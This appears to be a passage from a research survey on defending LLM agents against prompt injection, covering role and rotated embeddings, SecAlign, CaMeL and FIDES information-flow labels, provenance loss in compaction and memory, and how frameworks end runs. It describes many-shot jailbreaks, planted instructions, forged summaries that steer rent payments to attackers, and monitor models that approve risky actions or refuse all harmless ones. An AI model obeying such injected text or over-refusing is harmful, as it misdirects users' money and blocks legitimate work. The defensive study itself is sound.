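Panickssery and Ackerman tested the role vector on many-shot jailbreaks. In this attack, a user's message contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, and the model tends to continue the pattern as though it had written the assistant's replies itself. This becomes more likely as the number of examples grows, following a power law. They report that ordinary training lowers the starting point of that curve but doesn't change its steepness. In Llama 3, both versions of the role vector made the curve less steep, and the stronger version had the larger effect. They measured the probability of bad answers and did not report an attack success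 rate. The stronger version also made the model worse at continuing number sequences, a harmless task that also depends on picking up patterns from the prompt.

### Rotating the data

ASIDE changes the embedding of outside text without learning any new vectors. It leaves instructions alone and rotates every data token by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs:

(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, …) → (−x_2, x_1, −x_4, x_3, …).

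Suppose the word "join" appears once in the user's request and once in the Larkfield page's invitation to join its mailing list. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but this example uses four. Let the word's embedding be (0.6, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1), and the learned source vectors be (0.1, 0, 0, 0.1) for the user and (−0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0) for outside data.

| Method | "join" in the user's request | "join" on the shop's page |
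|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | (0.6, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1) |
| Segment embedding | (0.7, 0.2, −0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.4, 0.1) |
| ASIDE | (0.6, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.6, −0.1, −0.5) |

Segment embedding moves every word's embedding by the same amount in the same direction. The rotation keeps the embedding's length and turns it at a right angle to the original. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives −0.12 + 0.12 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, which confirms the right angle.

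ASIDE's rotation is a larger change than adding segment embeddings, and it appears to last through more of the model's layers. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instructions from data using the model's internal activations. With either method, the classifier was perfectly accurate on the embeddings. In later layers, its accuracy for the segment-embedding model fell to about that of an ordinary model, while its accuracy for ASIDE stayed higher. When the researchers left the embeddings of planted instructions unrotated in an otherwise unchanged ASIDE model, the model followed those instructions almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was causing much of the resistance.

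Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with segment embeddings and ordinary fine-tuning on six base models, using the same training data, which contained no attacks. The ordinary models had delimiters and a prompt that explained which part was data. Segment embeddings gave little or no consistent improvement over these models. On one test with Llama 2 13B, Wu and colleagues had found that segment embeddings reduced attack success from 49% to 34%, but Zverev and colleagues found a reduction only from 45% to 44%. The two groups used different versions of the training data, which may explain the gap. If it does, the benefit of segment embeddings is not very reliable.

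ASIDE's results are uneven. When the planted text came after the data, average attack success fell from 46% to 28%. When it came both before and after the data, the average fell from 45% to 36%, and nearly all of the drop came from Qwen 3 and Mistral. The other four models stayed at about 50%. Mistral also followed fewer legitimate instructions on one measure, 25% instead of 45%. Zverev and colleagues attribute this to a brittle measure, since another test showed a slight improvement, but a model that follows fewer instructions of any kind will also follow fewer planted ones.

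### A separate stream for each role

The most radical proposal, *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single sequence with a separate column of tokens for each role. At every step, the model reads one new token from each input column and writes one in each output column, or leaves the slot empty. The main reason for the design was to let an agent read a document, think about it and answer the user at the same time.

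With H streams, the probability of everything the model writes is

p = ∏_h ∏_t p( y_t^(h) | all tokens before step t in all H streams ),

where y_t^(h) is the token in stream h at step t. Each stream counts its positions from zero, and each token also gets a learned vector for its stream. The method thus contains a form of segment embedding, and the security comparison changes the vector, the positions and the layout together.

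For that comparison, Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B on the same data, both in a single stream and in separate streams for system, user and assistant. With separate streams, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 76% to 42% for Qwen2.5 and from 81% to 42% for Qwen3. In a game where the attacker tries to get a secret password out of the model, the success rate fell only from 98% to 96% and from 99% to 96%. These tests had no separate stream for tool output, and the attacks arrived in the user stream. Information can still pass between all the streams, so hostile text can influence the answer. Su and colleagues suggest one-way connections between streams as a next step.

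### Results side by side

| Method | Models | Attack success, before and after | Cost in usefulness | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | Five models; figure for Llama 3 8B | Strongest attack: over 40% with earlier defences, 8% after | None found at first; large for agents | Single prompts, later agents |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B (four others also trained) | Agent tasks: 14.7% → 1.9%; single tool calls: 53.8% → 0.5% | At most 2.7 points on eight tests | Multi-step agents |
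| Position gaps | Llama 3 8B; Gemma 2 9B | 67% → 38%; 30% → 8% | Accuracy 98% → 96% on password checks (Llama) | Single prompts |
| Segment embedding | Llama 2 13B (Llama 3 and 3.1 8B also trained) | 49% → 34% | Preferred answers 72.7% → 72.1% | Single prompts |
| Role embeddings | Llama 3 | No rate reported | Worse on number sequences | Single prompts |
| ASIDE | Six models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 46% → 28% on average | Preferred answers between 2.7 points down and 2.1 up; one model followed far fewer instructions | Single prompts |
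| Separate streams | Qwen2.5 7B; Qwen3 4B | 76% → 42%; 81% → 42% | None overall, by its developers' account | Single prompts |

Each row shows how a method compares with that group's own starting point, not how the methods rank against each other. Segment embedding, ASIDE and separate streams share a benchmark, but the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B that Su and colleagues trained failed it 76% of the time, while the one that Zverev and colleagues trained failed it 60% of the time.

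Only the SecAlign family has results on agents that take several steps, from AgentDojo and WASP, a web navigation test. On WASP, attackers achieved their full goal 2.4% of the time against the undefended Llama and never against Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign still completed 59.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 62.2% for the undefended Llama. These methods change how a model is trained and add a message type for outside data, but they don't mark individual tokens. No results from agents yet support the stronger claim that every token should carry its source. Zverev and colleagues chose to study only single exchanges because it is clear there what counts as instruction and what counts as data.

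The models companies have released show the same divide. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini on the instruction hierarchy, which Chen and colleagues regard as a generalisation of StruQ. Meta-SecAlign's 8B and 70B models are available for commercial use. The published work on source vectors, rotations, position gaps and streams describes research models. Closed models might use any of these methods without outsiders knowing.

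### Cost and untried attacks

None of these proposals involves training a model from scratch, which limits the expense. ASIDE adds no parameters, and fine-tuning one model took at most two to three hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Segment embedding adds four vectors, or about 16,000 parameters in a model with eight billion. Panickssery and Ackerman's training run took 15 minutes on one rented processor at about $1.50 an hour. Meta-SecAlign needs no human labelling, and the finished model runs at the same speed as before.

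These figures are for small models and short training runs, and Su and colleagues describe their training data as tiny by current standards. A large provider would also have to fit the change into the rest of its training. Panickssery and Ackerman see a risk in adding role vectors to a model that is already trained, because it can reduce its errors simply by learning to subtract the new vector, which restores its old behaviour and discards the role information. They would use role vectors from the start of instruction training.

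The harder objection is that new attacks may defeat these defences. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, note that recent defences often fall to adaptive attacks, which target the defence itself, and CAISI's red team had shown that success rates can rise considerably once attackers work on one particular model. Wu and colleagues concede that segment embedding offers limited robustness against such attackers. SecAlign, by contrast, held up against optimised attacks unlike those in its training. ASIDE and the stream models were trained without any attacks, so their resistance can't come from memorising them. Chen and colleagues call Meta-SecAlign an initial step and expect developers to combine it with controls outside the model.

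Edelman and colleagues note that the studies of role vectors, position gaps and streams did not test text that imitates reserved tokens, which is the attack that marking every token should defeat. They also note that a two-layer network could track roles correctly from the reserved tokens. But a model may not learn to do this, because less reliable cues work almost as well on its training data. Wang and colleagues agree that models learn whatever cue works in training. They doubt that better examples will ever cover all the wrong cues, so they want to make the right one stronger.

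Even a perfect mark would only record where text came from. An agent trained never to take instructions from rotated tokens would also ignore the instructions in a project's AGENTS.md file. More categories could help. Wu and colleagues suggest separate ones for tool output and web data, and Zverev and colleagues suggest further rotations. The harness would still have to decide each file's category before the model reads it.

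## The case for enforcing the boundary in the surrounding software

Role labels and source marks help a model decide which instructions to follow, but supporters of enforcement in software assume that the model will sometimes decide wrongly. The harness runs every tool call, so ordinary code in the harness can limit what outside text may influence, however convincing the text is. The same code could also check whether an agent may stop.

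Proponents' main argument is that attackers can keep trying. Human attackers succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts against the model that Guo and colleagues trained to follow the instruction hierarchy. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 500 would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, considers even a detector that catches 99% of new attacks useless, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

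### A planner that never reads the page

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) describes an early design of this kind, with two language models and a controller, which is an ordinary program. The privileged model takes the user's request and can request any tool, but it never receives outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The three would handle the bookshop question as follows.

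1. The controller gives the user's question to the privileged model, which asks for the shop's page.
2. The controller fetches the page, stores its text as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for the Saturday hours in VAR1. The controller puts the page's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name VAR2, and the controller fills in the hours before showing it to the user.

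The shop's invitation to join its mailing list reaches only the quarantined model, which can't fill in a form. If the hours are out of date, the user still gets the wrong time. Willison lets the privileged model read the quarantined model's answer only if it is chosen from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is on the list.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A user who pastes a stranger's text into a request also bypasses it. He doubted the alternative of asking the user to approve each risky action, since people learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

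### CaMeL and the history of each value

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so someone who can write in the notes may be able to change which address it returns. The privileged model would then send the document to the wrong person, even though it planned the right steps and never read the malicious text.

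The CaMeL system keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. Before the system reads any email, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, and sends the reminder there.

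A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. A stranger may have written the email, so the address taken from it is also suspect. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a set of rules about which calls are allowed. In this example, the policy always permits fetching an email but permits sending one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user. Values also carry tags listing who may read them, so a policy can stop a private document from going to an outsider.

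*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study with machine-checked proofs, shows that if an agent's plan is fixed in advance, an injection can't introduce new tool calls. It can at most corrupt one of the answers that the plan relies on. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can change the email's content but not its recipient.

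The tags can also miss a leak if they track data but ignore the program's branches. An injected answer can make the program choose a branch according to a private value. Anyone who sees which branch ran then learns something about that value, even though no tagged data reached them.

### How a label reaches the calendar

CaMeL's tracking is a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that attaches labels to data and passes them on to whatever a program computes from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft. In the simplest version, every value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The label of a computed value is the join, written ⊔, of the labels of its inputs:

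label(f(x_1, …, x_n)) = label(x_1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(x_n), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. This rule also covers a language model's answer. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the prompt affected the answer, so its label is the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. For privacy, a label can instead list the permitted readers, and the join keeps only the readers who appear on every list.

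In one example, the user asks an agent to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. One sender proposes Friday at 3 pm.

| Step | Result | Inputs | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness fetches the emails | Three texts, hidden in a variable | The senders' words | Untrusted |
| The quarantined model checks for a meeting request | "Yes" | A trusted question and the untrusted emails | Untrusted, but only a yes or no |
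| The quarantined model extracts the details | Friday, 3 pm | A trusted question and the untrusted emails | Untrusted |
| The harness creates the event | A calendar entry | The planner's decision and the extracted details | Untrusted |

The planner must read the "yes" before it can decide to create the event, so its decision depends on untrusted text. A policy that allowed only trusted decisions would block the event. FIDES therefore adds each value's type to the value's label. A policy can then make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. A hostile email could still cause an unwanted event or supply a false time, but it couldn't give the planner a new task.

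The label also passes to whatever the tool writes, so the calendar entry stays untrusted. If the agent reads the entry a week later, "Friday, 3 pm" is still a stranger's claim, even though it is now in the user's calendar.

CaMeL's planner writes a whole program in advance, while FIDES chooses one step at a time and hides only the results that would make its context less trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that without some hiding, the label on an agent's context soon becomes too restrictive. A single web page would make every later decision untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case as label explosion, in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

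### Programs written before the website loads

Web agents are harder to protect this way because a planner that can't access a website can't determine what its buttons do. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step workaround using an agent called Baya.

1. Before any user arrives, the developers write a catalogue of trusted operations for each website, such as a product search that returns names and prices. If the site offers no programming interface for an action, the operation works a browser behind the scenes.
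2. A coding model receives the user's request and the catalogue. It writes a Python program and tests it on simulated responses, without access to the website.
3. A separate engine runs the program on the live site. The program may ask a language model to interpret a piece of text, but that model has no tools.
4. If the program fails, the coding model gets an error message that contains no website content, and may rewrite the program up to three times.

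Step 4 requires trust in the site's error messages. If an error message repeated a stranger's words, those words would reach the model that writes the program. Chow and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. They also exclude attacks that change the outcome of a task without adding actions, such as a false product description that leads the agent to buy a counterfeit.

An earlier analysis of WebArena, a standard set of web tasks, found that a fixed program could handle all of them. For 81% of the tasks, it needed no language model while running, and for the other 19% it needed one only to interpret text. But people also ask for things like "do whatever the email from my boss says", which no program written before reading the email can do. A coding agent that must follow a project's AGENTS.md file has the same problem.

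*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents that work from screenshots. The planner has to anticipate whatever might appear on the screen, so its programs average 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. About half of the 40 are never used. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. No injection could add an action, but false information about the screen could still make the program take the wrong branch.

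### Security and usefulness together

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 84 injections, 48 on a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab and 36 on a forum called Postmill. None succeeded with any of three models. They compared Baya with an agent that had the same operations and a browser but chose each step after seeing the previous result. On Postmill with Claude Sonnet 4.6, no injection influenced that agent either, so Baya's stricter design brought no measurable gain in security there. Baya completed 61.1% of the ordinary tasks, while the other agent completed 91.7%.

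The result was the opposite with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Injections influenced the step-by-step agent in 52.8% of its Postmill runs, although none reached the attacker's final goal. The agent completed 27.8% of the tasks, compared with 77.8% for Baya. The benefit of the fixed program therefore depends heavily on how well the agent's model already resists outside text.

Baya also did better on a larger set of 581 tasks without attacks, completing 77.8% to the step-by-step agent's 66.7%. On the Postmill tasks in this set, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 84.0% and the step-by-step agent 38.7%. The 36 attack runs on Postmill combined nine attacks with two ordinary tasks each, so Baya's low score in those runs may reflect trouble with a few particular tasks. Baya cost about $0.70 and took 327 seconds per task on average, not including the cost and time of writing the catalogue, while the step-by-step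 agent cost $0.34 and took 87 seconds.

The losses are more consistent on AgentDojo, where two papers on rival systems, *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), tested both CaMeL and Progent. Progent keeps the usual agent loop, but a model first uses the user's request to choose which tool calls to permit, and ordinary code blocks the rest.

| Test | Agent | Successful injections | Ordinary tasks completed |
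|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | Ordinary loop | 152 | 84% |
| | Ordinary loop with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| | FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |
| AgentDojo, *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| | Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% |
| AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| | Progent | At least 20 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| Postmill, Chow and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Baya | 0 of 36 | 61.1% |
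| | Step-by-step agent | 0 of 36 | 91.7% |

Costa and colleagues' percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four workplaces. Their zeros are partly due to the setup, because they labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. In a real office, somebody would have to decide which fields to distrust and could miss one. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing on average 16% more tasks than the ordinary loop with the same checks.

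CaMeL's low scores come from developers of competing systems, who may not have got the best out of it. But the scores are close to the 37.5% that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) measured with CaMeL's policies switched on. The paper attributes that result to rules so strict that they make many tasks impossible. Its own agent completed roughly twice as many tasks by letting the programmer declare a particular outside value acceptable for a particular use, though this made it somewhat less secure.

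### Losing the source in a summary

Labels protect an agent only while they stay attached to the text. In a long task, the transcript eventually outgrows the model's context, and the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns. This step, called compaction, mixes the user's words with those of the agent and web pages. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls the result provenance loss. Later components still receive a claim, but without a record of whether it came from outside data, a model's inference or an authorised policy. A summary of the bookshop task might record "Saturday 10 to 4, checked against the notice on the door". The shop made that claim, but the agent would read it as its own finding.

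*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The harness inserted the conversation summary as a user message every time. A permission system such as Progent treats the latest user message as the user's request, so after a compaction it would derive its permissions from the summary.

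To measure the effect of deriving permissions from a compaction summary, the researchers attached Progent to an agent with banking tools and had it derive new permissions for each request. Progent normally derives them once per session, but the agent then completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 when Progent updated them. In the test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that contained a different number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed a payment to the notice's account, but those derived from the summary allowed one in 91% of cases with one permission-writing model and 59% with another.

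The result depended on how the summary was labeled. In a separate comparison, Progent permitted the attacker's payment in 17 of 30 runs when the summary was in the user's position, and in none of 28 when the harness appended the same summaries as tool results.

Careful summarising helps only in part. Two recent models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they left most false data unmarked. Fei and colleagues prove why a better summariser can't fix this. Let p_L be the probability that a permission system allows an action based on a genuine record, and p_A the probability for a forged one. For any system that sees only text and not its source,

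p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a forged notice looks just like a real one, TV is 0 and the system must treat both alike.

One proposed remedy gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the tagged messages unchanged through every compaction. The permission system reads only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary that compaction produces. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the permission system blocks all tool calls. In 40 attacked runs without this safeguard, the attack succeeded 7 times and the agent completed 9 of the user's tasks. With it, no attack succeeded and the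 agent completed 13 tasks, or 19 when the harness also moved the summary into a tool result.

These experiments show how Progent would fail, but neither product uses it. Codex has its own reviewer, which since October 15, 2026 has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues altered the saved summaries, the older version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 hostile calls and the newer one approved none. The reviewer no longer treats outside text in a summary as the user's request, but it does treat that text as the agent's own words. CaMeL allowed only 3 of 36 attacks after compaction, because it attaches permission to individual values instead of deriving it from the request.

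### Memory and delegation

Models also drop information about a text's source when nobody is attacking. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave models notes that an action was authorised, each labelled as unverified, and had the models summarise or compress them. Summarisers dropped the label in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that compressed notes for storage in memory dropped it in 36% to 90%.

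Losing the warning changed decisions when Hu had other models act as safety monitors and approve or refuse 40 risky actions. Llama 3.1 8B approved 5% with "unverified" in the note and 60% without it, and Qwen2.5 14B's approval rate rose from 9% to 98%. Most of the monitors were small open-weight models, and three of the eleven approved nearly everything even with the warning. The warning also made some monitors too cautious, and in the test of the complete chain, Qwen2.5 14B refused every harmless request that carried it. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models but not others, and Hu concludes that a claim's verification status should be passed along as structured data attached to the claim.

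*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about long-term memory. Filtering stored memories by source failed when the summariser had already discarded the source. Readable notes about the source weren't enough; the harness still had to check each action before running it. FIDES doesn't solve this because, as *MemLineage* (2026) points out, it erases its labels at the end of each run. MemLineage instead stores a label in every memory record and signs the record cryptographically, so nobody can change the label unnoticed.

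Delegation can remove the label that marks text as outside data, even when every agent enforces the boundary. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent hands subtasks to others. Each agent ran CaMeL, yet outside text that one agent handled as data could reach the next as part of its user's request. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% when agents also passed outside data through a separate, labelled channel. The channel's practical gain was small, but it addressed a failure of the guarantee that makes CaMeL appealing. It also made the systems somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with more capable models.

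*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that all six coding harnesses tested could present outside text to a model under a more trusted label than the text originally had.

Developer documentation now covers some of these risks. *Trusted Message History*, a page in the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, warns that an agent treats its message history as trusted, and that a forged tool result in it can misrepresent what a tool returned. It advises developers to build the history only from their own application's records, stored where only the application can write. Microsoft, which also warns about altered conversations, tells developers to vet any add-on that supplies history or context, because it can insert messages under any role, including system.

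## The case for an explicit final-answer or stop step

A harness has to determine when a task is over and which text to give the user as the answer. Supporters of an explicit final-answer step want the agent to declare both. Under this design, text counts as the agent's conclusion only if the agent submits it through a dedicated action or output, and everything else in the transcript is working material.

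This view comes mostly from agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build a harness. Framework developers usually add a stop step to keep a run from ending early or going on forever, and rarely present it as a defence against outside text. Whether it can serve as one depends on who can write the stop signal.

### How 17 frameworks end a run

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used frameworks decide whether to continue after a turn. In 13, the decision depends on something the model generated. In three, the harness decides from its own records, for example when a developer's code returns a stop event. The documentation for the remaining framework, CrewAI, gives a maximum number of iterations but no rule for normal completion.

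Six of the 13 frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, end a run when the model takes a turn without calling a tool. Hugging Face's smolagents, Google's Agent Development Kit and the classic version of AutoGPT provide a terminal tool, which the model calls to finish. CAMEL and Microsoft's AutoGen search the text for an agreed phrase. The documentation for MetaGPT and Mastra doesn't specify what form the model's signal takes.

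The researchers chose the frameworks for coverage and classified each by its usual configuration, so the counts don't show how many working agents use each design. They also read the source code of five systems that run inside finished products, such as voice assistants, home automation and coding agents. All five look for tool calls rather than a phrase.

### Phrases in messages and command output

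The simplest stop signal is a set word or phrase. The developer tells the model to write it when it has finished, and ordinary code checks for it. In an example from *Termination*, a page of Microsoft's AutoGen documentation, one agent writes a haiku and another criticises it, then writes "APPROVE" once it is satisfied. After each agent's turn, the harness passes the new messages to a stop condition, which returns either a stop message or nothing.

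A stop phrase works with any model, including one not trained for function calling. But the phrase is ordinary text, so anyone whose words get into the searched messages can trigger the stop. AutoGen's condition checks whether a message mentions the phrase, so a critic that wrote "I can't APPROVE this yet" would presumably also end the run, as would one that quoted the word from a web page.

AutoGen partly solves this by letting developers restrict the search to messages from particular agents, according to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*. A harness could then react to "exit" only when it comes from the user. However, the restriction relies on the name on the message, and AutoGen labels a tool's output with the name of the agent that called the tool. In one log that Microsoft prints, the critic calls a tool that returns nothing, and the next entry is a message from the critic that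 reads "None". If the tool had returned a web page, the page's text would apparently have appeared there under the critic's name.

Some coding agents signal completion through a command's output. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a small agent that finishes when a command's output starts with a fixed marker. The model ends its run by issuing a command that prints the marker, so the stop signal arrives through the same channel as file contents. A marker later in the output has no effect, but a command that displayed a file beginning with the marker would end the run, and the output alone wouldn't distinguish this from a deliberate stop. This is unlikely to happen by chance, except perhaps when an agent is working on mini-swe-agent's own test files.

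Function calling doesn't remove this ambiguity. EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic* documents a test in which agents repair real software. By default, the model requests each command through a structured function call, but it still submits its work by printing the marker followed by the patch, so the harness has to detect the end of the task in free text.

### A turn without a tool call

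Most of the surveyed frameworks avoid this problem by checking the structure of the model's response. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the Agents SDK, defines a final output as text of the desired type with no tool calls. A web page can't satisfy that rule itself because it isn't a response from the model, though it can influence what the model writes.

But the model can satisfy the rule by accident. Suppose the bookshop agent writes "I'll compare this with the map listing next" and fails to attach the tool call. The harness ends the run and gives the user that sentence as the answer. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that this rule makes every plain-language turn an implicit stop signal. They also found that OpenHands, a coding agent, records such a run as finished, which its code defines as having completed the task. The code has a separate status for stuck agents.

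A required type makes such accidents less likely. Pydantic, which develops a Python framework for agents, gives the example of an agent that checks a roulette bet. The agent must return true or false, and the framework validates the result. A developer could similarly require the bookshop agent to return an opening time and a closing time. A remark about the map listing or a paragraph copied from the page would then fail validation.

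### Terminal tools and final channels

With a terminal tool, called `final_answer` in smolagents, the model declares that it has finished by calling the tool. According to Hugging Face's *Agents*, the reference page for version 1.26, each step of a run returns either nothing or the final answer. In jcleee's copy of the tool's code, *First_agent_template / tools /final_answer.py*, the only working line returns whatever answer the model supplied.

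AutoGen supports the same design. In another version of the haiku example, the critic has a tool named `approve` with an empty body, and the run ends when the harness executes it. The critic can now discuss approval in its feedback without ending the run.

Strands Agents' *strands.experimental.tools.stop.stop* describes an experimental tool that sets a flag in the run's internal state, which the loop checks after running the turn's tools. The flag predates the tool, so other tools can presumably set it too. That gives the programmers who write the tools some power to end a run, but gives none to people who write the text the tools return.

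OpenAI's Harmony format uses a separate channel for the answer instead of a terminal tool. Assistant messages go on the analysis channel for reasoning, the commentary channel for function calls, or the final channel for answers to the user. The model can also use the commentary channel for a preamble, which tells the user what it is about to do. The sentence about the map listing would belong there and would not count as an answer. Function tool results come back on the commentary channel under the tool's name, so the shop's text never arrives on the final channel.

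The harness checks for the reserved end-of-answer token only while the model is generating. OpenAI tells developers to replace it with the ordinary end-of-message token when the harness stores the reply for later turns, so the completion signal never appears in the history that the model receives. After a final answer, the harness should generally also drop the reasoning that led to it. If the user asks a further question, the model then receives its earlier answer without that reasoning.

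### Asking for another turn

The loop can also stop by default and continue only on request. MemGPT, a 2023 research system that gives an agent long-term memory, lets the model attach a flag to a tool call to request another turn. Without the flag, the harness runs the tool and waits for a new event, such as a user message. If the model omits a necessary flag, the task stays unfinished, whereas omitting a stop call can keep the loop running.

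Wang and colleagues found that in Pipecat and LiveKit Agents, two frameworks for voice assistants, a tool that returns nothing does not trigger another model turn. This is convenient when the tool plays a song and the agent has nothing to add. But if the tool is a search and the developer passes an empty response straight through, the outside service determines whether the agent speaks again.

### A tool's output as the answer

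Some settings let an agent finish without the model declaring a final answer. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK sends every tool result back to the model. OpenAI says that with `stop_on_first_tool`, the first tool's output becomes the final response and the model never reads it. Another setting does the same for tools that the developer names.

*Introduce tool_use_behavior on agents* (rm-openai, 2025) gives two reasons for letting an agent return a tool's output as its final answer. First, sending each tool result back requires another call to the model, and sometimes the tool's output is all the user needs. Second, an agent that must call a tool on every turn would never stop. Returning the output directly is sensible for a calculator or a booking reference, but with a tool that opens web pages, it presents text written by a third party as the agent's answer.

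Agno's *Stop After Tool Call* shows this with a web search. The agent stops as soon as the search returns, and the user sees the results directly. Agno warns that the settings don't apply to the news search in the same toolkit, so the model's choice of search can determine whether the user gets raw results or the model's account of them. According to Hashmi's *Tool Behavior*, OpenAI's hosted tools, including web search, return their results to the model regardless of the setting.

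Direct output isn't necessarily misleading. A user who sees a list labelled as search results knows that the agent didn't write it, and may prefer it to a summary that could introduce errors. But if the harness puts the text in the field for the agent's answer, later software can't distinguish it from an answer the agent endorsed.

### Limits and checks in the harness

A model that decides when to stop may also fail to stop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe a program that kept querying a model as long as its responses requested another web search, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round also lengthened the message history. The loop could end if the model stopped requesting searches, but Hou and colleagues don't count this as a firm bound, since the model's output controls it. They analyzed 6,549 agent repositories, flagged 74 possible endless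 loops, and confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Outsiders can exploit such loops through a document or link that keeps the agent retrying.

Most frameworks therefore add a limit that the model can't change. The default is 20 steps in smolagents and 500 iterations in OpenHands, and mini-swe-agent can also stop at a maximum cost. An agent stopped by a limit may not have produced an answer, so the harness needs something else to give the user. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error by default, but developers can supply a fallback message, such as an apology for not finishing, which the SDK returns as the final output. That output comes from the developer rather than from the model or an outsider.

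The harness can also check an answer before accepting it. In smolagents, a developer can add functions that receive the proposed answer and the agent's memory and return yes or no. A check for the bookshop agent might require that it had opened a second source. *AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to judge whether the evidence covers the request before the harness continues, writes an answer or stops.

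### Who can write the signal

| What ends the run | Who can produce it | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase in the messages | Anyone whose text the harness searches | Usually the message with the phrase |
| A marker at the start of command output | The model, or a file or program that prints the marker first | The rest of the output |
| A turn without a tool call | The model, perhaps by accident | The model's latest message |
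| A terminal tool | The model | The argument of the call |
| A message on the final channel | The model | That message |
| No request for another turn | The model, by leaving it out | Whatever the model has already sent |
| An empty tool result | The tool, or the service behind it | Nothing new |
| The first tool result | The model by choosing a tool, under a rule the developer set | The tool's output, which a stranger may have written |
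| A turn or cost limit | The harness | An error or a message from the developer |

Suppose the Larkfield Books page also has a weekly literary quiz and prints last week's solution as "Final answer: Middlemarch". The user has asked only for the Saturday hours.

In a text-only design, the harness might search everything added to the transcript for the words "Final answer:". When the agent asks for the page, the harness pastes it in, and the parser finds the phrase, ends the run and returns "Middlemarch" to the user. No one attacked the agent, and the model made no mistake, because the run ended before it could read the page. If the parser searched only the text that the model generated, the page could no longer end the run by itself, but the model still could, by copying out the quiz line while it looked for the hours.

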